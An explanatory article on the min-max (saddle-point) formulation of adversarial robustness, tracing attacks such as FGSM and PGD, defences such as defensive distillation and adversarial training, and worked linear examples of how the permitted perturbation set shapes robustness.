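# The min-max (saddle-point) formulation of adversarial robustness

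## Adversarial examples and the defences tried before 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a change to a photograph's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier answer "ostrich", even though it labelled the original correctly. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on images, but it affects any model that people try to fool, including spam filters and malware detectors.

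Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the min-max, or saddle-point, formulation of robustness its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote robustness as the single optimisation problem of choosing model parameters that keep the average loss small even when an attacker replaces every input with the worst one within a stated range. The attack and the mathematics already existed. The new part was mostly the order of work, since they specified the attacker's powers before choosing a training method, while most defences of the preceding years had started with the method.

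### Training a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier has a fixed structure and many adjustable parameters θ, which determine what it computes. The network produces one score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

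Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. This is the loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Ideally one would minimise the risk, meaning the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs that the model will meet. Nobody knows that distribution. As Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, set out, practitioners therefore minimise the average over n labelled training examples:

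$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on a small batch of training images, moves θ a small step against the gradient, and repeats. The formula includes the loss only at the training images themselves, so a model can have a tiny average loss and still be wrong at points very close to every one of them.

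### Measuring a small change

To speak of a "slight" change δ one needs a way to measure it, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length. The budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have.

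With ε = 8 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker may change every value in an image at once, each by at most 8. For values that run from 0 to 255, this is about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, since values cannot be negative. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 443. Turning one black pixel white gives nearly the same ℓ2 distance, about 442, but an ℓ∞ distance of 255. The two norms therefore permit quite different attacks, and a claim of robustness means little without the norm and the budget.

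### Finding the weakness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. The exact problem is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a weight at which the network gave that label. They succeeded on every image they tried.

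One of their networks classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard set of small grey images, with 1.64% test error. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The network was vulnerable only to changes in particular directions, which testing with random noise would rarely have found.

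In security research, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper reposted in 2017. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first demonstration that an attacker could evade learned classifiers by optimisation, ahead of the discovery in deep networks. They began by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase keyword counts, up to a maximum number of additions. The attack took gradient steps and returned to the permitted region whenever it left it, as does projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues later relied on. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious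 file past a linear detector.

The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested looked much more robust, largely because the attack's search stalled. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the malicious file towards typical harmless ones, the attack started moving again and evasion rose.

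### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was too slow for routine use. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced it with a single step derived from an argument about linear models. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by nearly 8, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

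Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, with θ held fixed. The sign comes from a linear approximation of the loss near x, in which a change δ raises the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. Since each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, each term is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and size ε. This δ is the exact worst case in the ℓ∞ norm for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, but for a deep network it is a guess whose accuracy depends on how close to linear the loss is across the permitted region.

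At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a maxout network (a strong design of the time) to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, and computing it directly requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these parameters. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines a white-box attacker as also having the training data and any other information about the model, which would include any defence it uses. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The lecture notes *IFT 6756* by Godbout, Mercier and Raparthy (2021) add stricter versions in which queries are limited or the attacker has no access to the model at all. An attacker with only query access can still estimate the gradient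 by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring how much the loss changes.

Keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Szegedy and colleagues tested each of six MNIST models on the examples made for the others. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair, so the examples transferred, but unevenly. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a surrogate model for this purpose, using 100 collected files labelled with the target's own predictions. Attacks built on the surrogate evaded the target only slightly less often than an attack with full knowledge.

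### Defences built against known attacks

The obvious remedy was to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues took half of the training loss from the clean image and half from its FGSM version, and recomputed the FGSM examples as the parameters changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or worse, which shows that the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation. They also remarked that the procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary. But they measured the result with the same attack they had trained on, so the 17.9% figure doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who takes ten smaller steps.

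Defensive distillation took another route, and its fate is the clearest case of the period. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, changed the softmax by dividing the scores z by a temperature T:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Defensive distillation, as described in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), starts by training a network at a high temperature and recording the probabilities it assigns to the training images. A second network is then trained at the same temperature with those probabilities as its labels, and is used with the temperature set back to 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that attack success dropped from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another, while accuracy fell by less than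 1.37 percentage points.

Defensive distillation was broken within a year. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced its success to the size of the scores. A network trained at temperature T learns scores roughly T times larger than usual, and these saturate the softmax when the network is run at T = 1. Suppose the correct label would normally lead by 5 points. After training at T = 20, the value that suited MNIST, it leads by about 100, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores shrinks from just under 0.01 to around 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for the attack to use. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down before the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The network then assigned their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average.

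In a second paper the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attacks all failed on these networks. Their new attacks succeeded, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find was unrelated to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). Distillation had left the adversarial examples in place but disabled the usual methods of finding them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists a substitute-model attack among those that defeat distillation, as expected, because an attacker who computes gradients on a separate model never needs those of the defended one. This condition is called gradient masking, and a 2018 study of "obfuscated gradients" found it in a series of later defences.

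The trouble with these defences lay in how their claims were framed. "Attack success fell to 0.45%" describes the result of one search procedure. It does not identify a set of inputs on which the network is supposed to be right, so a better search can defeat the defence even if the original measurement was accurate. Mądry and colleagues criticised the field as a whole on these grounds, arguing that one could never be sure that an attack had found the worst example, or that a defence ruled out any well-defined class of attacks. Biggio and colleagues had specified what their attacker could do, but defences for deep networks seldom came with guarantees stated in those terms.

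### Where the min-max idea came from

Statistics already had a suitable kind of guarantee. Mądry and colleagues trace theirs to Abraham Wald, who in papers of 1939 and 1945 considered a statistician choosing a decision rule without knowing which state of the world produced the data. Every rule has some risk in each state. Wald proposed choosing the rule whose highest risk across all states is lowest.

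Robust optimisation, which Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski set out in a 2009 book of that name, applies the same thinking to planning with unreliable numbers. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, meaning every value the data might take, and picks the solution that does best in the worst case within it. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, give an example that works out exactly. Suppose one fits a linear model by least squares, but the data matrix A may be off by any Δ of size up to γ. Then

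$$\min_x \max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \gamma} \|(A+\Delta)x - b\|_2 \;=\; \min_x\ \|Ax-b\|_2 + \gamma\|x\|_2$$

Guarding against the worst error in the data amounts to penalising large coefficients. A formula replaces the inner maximum, leaving an ordinary minimisation. The same happens in adversarial logistic regression, where the worst ℓ∞ change reduces the model's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, but there is no such formula for deep networks.

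Two groups nevertheless wrote down the min-max training problem for neural networks in November 2015, Shaham and colleagues and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. In common notation both had

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Both then treated the inner maximum as too hard to compute and replaced the loss with its linear approximation, which can be maximised in one step. In the ℓ∞ norm, that step is FGSM. In the ℓ2 norm, it moves along the gradient, and in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes, it alters a single pixel.

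The results were encouraging but a little hard to interpret. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 MNIST examples that fooled an ordinary network, and their ℓ∞-trained network classified 79.96% of them correctly. This was a transfer test, because the examples had been made for the ordinary network. For fresh attacks on the trained network, they used only FGSM. Huang and colleagues attacked each network with examples made for it. On MNIST, with ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a convolutional network trained with their method kept 96.3% accuracy under the strongest of their one-step attacks, compared with 90.4% for Goodfellow's method and 50.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the advantage nearly vanished once they added batch normalisation, a common device for stabilising training. Their method then kept 75.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for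 a network with no adversarial training.

The min-max objective was published two years before Mądry and colleagues took it up, but the earlier work made no serious attempt to find the inner maximum, in training or in testing. Mądry and colleagues illustrated the consequence with a result from Shaham and colleagues, who had reported about 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

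## The min-max objective and what each part of it fixes

Mądry and colleagues kept the objective that Shaham's and Huang's groups had written down in 2015, but they averaged over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a training set, and they left the set of permitted changes open:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

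In the formula, (x, y) is an input and its correct label, drawn at random from the distribution 𝒟. The perturbation δ is a list of numbers as long as x, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss on the changed input, measured against the original label. The max is the highest loss that any δ in S can produce, and 𝔼 averages it over inputs. The result, ρ(θ), is the adversarial loss of the model with parameters θ. The min over θ selects the parameters with the lowest adversarial loss.

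The objective has an inner maximisation and an outer minimisation. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk on the same work, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues equated the inner maximisation, which evaluates a model's adversarial loss, with finding the best attack on that model. They equated solving the whole problem with adversarial training.

If S contains only the zero change, ρ(θ) is the ordinary risk, so ordinary training is a special case. If S also contains other changes, ρ(θ) is at least as high as the ordinary risk. For a two-class problem with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the difference between ρ(θ) and the ordinary risk is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change can carry across the decision boundary. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) starts from the same min-max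 objective and builds on a result that rewrites this difference as ε times a measure of the boundary's length. For small ε, the measure approaches the ordinary length, weighted by how densely the data lie along the boundary. Min-max training therefore penalises long decision boundaries that pass through regions dense with data.

### Where the attacker's properties sit

Every assumption about the attacker comes from S, L, or the position of the max, since the formula has no symbol for the attacker.

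S is the set of changes the attacker may make to an input. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, left the choice of S open. They listed changes with a small ℓp norm, rotations and shifts of the image, and changes to the features that another network computes, and invited readers to add any other perturbation they needed. The set may also differ from input to input. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, gave every data point its own budget εᵢ, which is zero for a point that the attacker cannot change. For images, the set also has to depend on the input, because pixel values must stay within their range.

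In this formula, the attacker can change only the input, not the label y, the parameters θ or the training data. A small ρ(θ) therefore does not protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Mądry and Kolter accordingly treated poisoning as a separate threat that arises before the model exists.

The attacker's knowledge comes from the order of the two operations. Since the max stands inside the min, the attacker picks δ after the parameters are fixed, and picks afresh for every candidate θ. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes this as letting the adversary move second, with full knowledge of the classifier. One can make this explicit by rewriting the adversarial loss as

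$$\rho(\theta) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\ x + a(\theta,x,y),\ y)\big]$$

where a ranges over all functions whose values lie in S. An attack algorithm such as FGSM is one such function. Its arguments show what the attacker can use: the parameters, the exact input and the correct label. If the defender puts a filter in front of the network, the filter is part of the function that the model computes, so the attacker knows that too.

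A black-box attacker, who can't read θ, has fewer functions to choose from. A maximum over fewer options can't be larger, so ρ(θ) is also an upper bound on the average loss such an attacker can cause. The defender therefore doesn't need to guess how much an attacker will learn about the model.

The loss L defines the attacker's goal. If L is the cross-entropy of the correct label y, the attacker tries to make the model as wrong as possible, and any wrong label will do. An attacker may instead want the model to predict a particular label y_t. For this targeted attack, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) replaces y with y_t and reverses the direction of the gradient steps, so that the search lowers the loss for y_t.

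With the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, ρ(θ) is the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer, so robust accuracy is 1 − ρ(θ). Training needs a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which also bounds this share. When the model answers wrongly, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label has probability at most one half and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. The share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified is therefore at most ρ(θ)/0.69, with ρ(θ) now computed using cross-entropy. For example, a ρ(θ) of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of inputs are vulnerable, but above 0.69 the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

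The objective does not limit the attacker's computing power, so the function a counts towards the maximum even if no computer could evaluate it in a reasonable time. One could assume a weaker attacker, such as one who cannot solve the very large integer programs that would find the exact worst case for a big network, but the tutorial chapter warns that an attacker's "power" in this sense is hard to define precisely. Mądry and colleagues brought computation in later, through the first-order adversary, who uses only the loss and its gradient.

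The expectation favours the defender by assuming that the attacker doesn't choose the starting input. That is reasonable for a camera on a road, where the inputs are whatever passes by. It is less reasonable for an attacker who has a thousand malicious files and needs only one to get through. If 5% of inputs are vulnerable, an attacker who can try 100 independently drawn inputs has about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable. The average ρ(θ) is a poor measure of the risk from that attacker, even if its value is exactly right.

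### One change for each input or one for all

The max also stands inside the expectation, so the attacker can fit δ to each input separately. Moving it outside describes an attacker who has to commit to a single perturbation for every input. Mummadi and colleagues defined the two quantities side by side, together with the ordinary risk, and proved that for any S that includes the zero change

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

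The first inequality holds because the universal attacker can leave every input unchanged. The second holds because an attacker who can tailor δ to each input can also use the same δ for all of them.

A classifier's error can differ greatly between no attack, a universal attack that applies one shift to all inputs, and a tailored attack that chooses a shift for each input. Suppose a classifier answers "plus" for positive numbers and "minus" for negative ones. Half of the inputs are 0.3 with the label plus, half are −0.3 with the label minus, and the attacker may shift a number by up to 0.5. Without an attack, the error is zero. A universal shift of −0.5 turns 0.3 into −0.2, which is misclassified, and −0.3 into −0.8, which is still classified correctly, so the classifier gets half of the inputs wrong. A tailored attack can move every input across zero, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

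Which of the two attackers is realistic depends on the setting. Mummadi and colleagues cite an attack with a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to every image the camera takes. This attacker doesn't see the images beforehand and computes nothing while the camera runs. Against such an attacker, the standard objective is stricter than necessary, which lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Mummadi and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training gave strong protection against universal perturbations but reduced this accuracy considerably.

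They therefore trained against an attacker of intermediate strength. Their method splits each batch of images into groups of s and computes one shared perturbation for each group. With s = 1, this is the standard objective. Each doubling of s lowers the maximum loss the attacker can cause or leaves it unchanged, but that loss never falls below the universal risk. The defended networks lost at most 5% in accuracy. Their robustness to universal attacks rose threefold on a 200-class subset of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and fivefold on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel.

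Sharing a perturbation across inputs also exposed a problem with cross-entropy as the attacker's goal. The loss has no upper limit, so a shared δ can reach a high average loss by making the model very confident in a few errors while leaving other inputs correct. Two inputs with losses of 10 and 0.1 average about 5, whereas two errors with a loss of 1 each average only 1, even though the second result is worse for a defender who counts mistakes. Mummadi and colleagues capped the attacker's loss at −log 0.2, about 1.6, so greater confidence in an error doesn't raise the loss past that point. The standard objective doesn't have this problem because it maximizes the loss on each input separately, so a higher loss on one input can't make up for a lower loss on another.

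### What can be settled before training

The definition of ρ(θ) depends only on S, L and 𝒟, not on any attack algorithm. The architecture and training method affect its value only through the function that the finished model computes. One can therefore choose S first and then measure any model against it, whether or not its developer used adversarial training.

In their talk, Mądry and colleagues contrasted this with the "arms race" of the preceding years. In one round, defensive distillation was proposed and then broken. In another, FGSM led to defences that simplify the input or combine several networks, which were then broken by better-tuned optimisation. Mądry and colleagues proposed starting with a precise threat model, which also specifies what one accepts being vulnerable to, and designing the defence around the intended guarantee.

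A guarantee of this kind covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because any method that stays within S produces some δ in S, and the maximum already includes that δ. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no permitted attack will fool the network. Strictly, this holds only when the loss is zero or nearly zero, because ρ(θ) is an average. At any higher value, the bound of ρ(θ)/0.69 still allows for some vulnerable inputs. The guarantee also requires the true maximum loss to be low, and a low loss under one particular attack doesn't establish that.

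Even with S fixed in advance, the lowest adversarial loss that training can reach depends on the architecture, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out. The attack and the training use the same loss function L, so a poor choice of L distorts both. The trained model also depends on S itself, which is easiest to see where the inner maximum has an exact solution.

### The linear case in full

Suppose each input x has a label y of +1 or −1, and a linear model with weights w and offset b predicts the label from the sign of w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, so the attacker can raise the loss only by lowering the margin.

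A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin. In the ℓ∞ norm, the worst δ is the FGSM step, δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the ℓ2 norm, the best direction is straight against w, and the margin falls by ε times the length of w. In the ℓ1 norm, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker spends all of it on the input value with the largest weight. The general rule is

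$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big)$$

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, meaning the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that the inner maximum has a closed form for other convex, decreasing losses, including the exponential and hinge losses. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) states a version for any norm and any loss that is convex in the model's output. This covers regression, where a prediction can be too high or too low, so the attacker shifts the output up or down by ε‖w‖\*, whichever gives the higher loss.

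Let w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1. The clean margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute values of the weights sum to 3, and the largest is 2. The length of w is √5 ≈ 2.24.

| Permitted changes | Worst δ | Margin lost | Worst margin | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | holds |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | (−0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | holds |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.85 | fails |
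| ℓ2, ε = 0.6 | (−0.54, 0.27) | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.62 | holds |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | holds |

In the failing case, the attacked input is (0.4, 1.1), and 2 × 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.3, so the model gives the wrong label. The model and the original input are the same in every row, so whether the answer is robust depends only on S. The label stays correct under every ℓ∞ change below 0.5, every ℓ2 change below about 0.67 and every ℓ1 change below 0.75.

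The ℓ2 disc of radius 0.6 lies inside the ℓ∞ square of the same radius, and the ℓ∞ attacker succeeds by moving to a corner of the square, 0.85 from the original point. The difference grows with the number of input values. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and weights of equal size, an ℓ∞ attacker reduces the margin by about 55 times as much as an ℓ2 attacker with the same ε.

Because the formula is exact, it can show that a linear model is weak without any doubt about the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. For a given linear model, the worst δ depends only on the input's label, so the attack adds one of two fixed patterns.

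Min-max training of a linear model is ordinary training with ε‖w‖\* inside the loss. Under ℓ∞ attacks this resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that the adversarial term is instead subtracted from the margin, so its effect fades once the margin is large. If the weights above classify another input with a margin of 10, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.6 reduces the margin to 8.2 and raises the loss from about 0.00005 to 0.0003. Weight decay with the same coefficient would add 1.8 to the loss whatever the margin.

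"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that weight decay overestimates the attacker even more for deep networks than for linear models, because it penalizes weights as if an attacker could exploit each one separately, when no single perturbation δ can exploit them all. In the paper's experiments with maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error.

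### How the trained model depends on S

When the weights come from training rather than being fixed, S changes them as well as the verdict. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies gradient descent on the ℓ∞ version of the logistic objective, for data that a linear model can separate even after every permitted change. It proves that the direction of w converges to the one that maximizes the smallest worst-case margin in the data. This holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof needed extremely small steps.

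A data set of two points from one of their proofs is small enough to solve by hand. The points are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with the label +1, and the model has no offset. For non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, the first point always has the smaller worst-case margin, which is

$$0.5\,w_1+0.25\,w_2-\varepsilon(w_1+w_2)=(0.5-\varepsilon)\,w_1+(0.25-\varepsilon)\,w_2$$

Among weight vectors of length 1, the best one is proportional to (0.5 − ε, 0.25 − ε). Without an attacker, training heads towards (0.89, 0.45). With ε = 0.1 the target is (0.94, 0.35), and with ε = 0.25 it is (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. An attacker with that budget can reduce the second feature of the first point to zero, so putting weight on it doesn't help.

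Salehi and Hassibi proved that if every point has the same ℓ2 attack budget, the robust classifier points in the same direction as the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, and it exists as long as the budget is smaller than the distance from the nearest point to the boundary. The direction stays the same because the ℓ2 penalty is ε times the length of w, which doesn't depend on w's direction. The ℓ∞ penalty uses the sum of absolute weights, which does vary with direction for a fixed length, so ℓ∞ training favours directions that rely on fewer features. When the ℓ2 budgets differ between points, those with larger budgets have to lie farther from the boundary.

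A developer who chooses S therefore partly chooses which features the model will use. So training against one set of changes doesn't guarantee robustness to another, and the tutorial chapter says that one shouldn't expect a model trained under one attack model to resist a completely different one. The formula doesn't specify how to choose S well, so its user has to solve that problem separately.

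### Earlier attacks and defences as approximate solutions

Deep networks have no such closed form, and Mądry and colleagues interpret most of the earlier literature as attempts to manage without one. FGSM is a one-step attack that approximates the inner maximisation. A variant starts FGSM from a random point, and PGD takes many small steps. All three search the same set S for the same maximum, so one can rank them by the loss they reach. Mądry and colleagues added in their talk that earlier attacks had mostly evaluated the adversarial loss in a rather ad hoc way.

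The attacks of Szegedy's group and of Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that alters the label, with no fixed budget. This problem and the fixed-budget one are easy to convert into each other, because an input has an adversarial example within budget ε exactly when its smallest successful change is no larger than ε. Mummadi and colleagues defined the robustness of a whole model in a similar way, as the smallest ε at which the error rate under attack reaches a chosen level.

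Training on FGSM examples amounts to solving the min-max problem with a linearised loss, which Shaham's and Huang's groups also used. Goodfellow's version kept half of the weight on clean images, so it minimised a mixture of the adversarial loss and the ordinary risk. Mummadi and colleagues gave this mixture an adjustable weight. Setting the weight on the clean part to zero gives the pure min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues interpreted training against several attacks at once as a more thorough approximation of the inner maximum.

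Training on random noise replaces the max with an average over S. An average can't exceed a maximum, so the training objective may be far below ρ(θ). This is consistent with the poor results Goodfellow and colleagues got from training on noise.

Another method from 2017, ensemble adversarial training, takes its perturbations from attacks on other, similar networks. These perturbations lie in S, but they maximize the loss at the other networks' parameters rather than at θ, the parameters being trained. Mądry and colleagues reported that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way when it can use their own gradients.

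Defensive distillation fits less well because its training involves no attacker, but the formula still explains its failure. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same positive temperature doesn't change which score is highest. Running the network at a different temperature therefore doesn't change its label at any point of S, so its robust accuracy stays the same.

Every attack in this list, if it stays within S, finds a loss that is at most the true maximum. Training on such an attack's output therefore reduces a lower bound on ρ(θ), and that bound can fall while ρ(θ) stays high. The protection gained from training then depends on how close the attack comes to the maximum.

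## Solving the inner maximisation: attacks from below, certificates from above

Computing the exact inner maximum for a deep network is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Researchers therefore approximate the maximum from two sides. An attack gives a lower bound, and a certification method gives an upper bound by proving that no change in S can push the loss above it.

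### Projected gradient descent

PGD is the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in both training and testing. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted set around the input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. If the result lies outside the permitted set, return to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
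4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

In the ℓ∞ norm, the projection treats each pixel separately. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and ε = 8, it may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the step size is 2, a positive gradient at this pixel moves it to 107 on the first step. If the gradient is still positive, the second step would take it to 109, so PGD clips it to 108. The pixel stays there as long as its gradient is positive. If changes to other pixels turn its gradient negative, the next step moves it back to 106.

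FGSM can't make that correction because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image. Suppose changing a single pixel by δ gives a loss of 10 − (δ − 3)²/10. The loss is 9.1 at the original image and peaks at 10 when δ = 3. The gradient at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the loss is 7.5, lower than at the original image. PGD, starting at 0 with steps of 2, moves to 2 and then alternates between 4 and 2, where the loss is 9.9 at both points.

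On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8 (8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale), and used 20 steps for their hardest test. During training they gave each image one random start per pass through the data, since it would get a new one on the next pass.

### Many maxima with similar losses

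The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so it can have many separate peaks, and a gradient method may stop at a low one. Shaham's and Huang's groups had linearised the loss for this reason. Mądry and colleagues instead measured how much the peaks differ in height. They ran PGD from 10⁵ random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

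The runs ended at many different points. These were about as far apart as two points chosen at random in the permitted box, which for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8 is about 362 in the ℓ2 norm, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Yet for each image and network the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there would not have led to them.

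If the local maxima of the loss all have about the same value, it hardly matters which one the attack finds. This is why Mądry and colleagues called the inner problem tractable even though it is non-concave.

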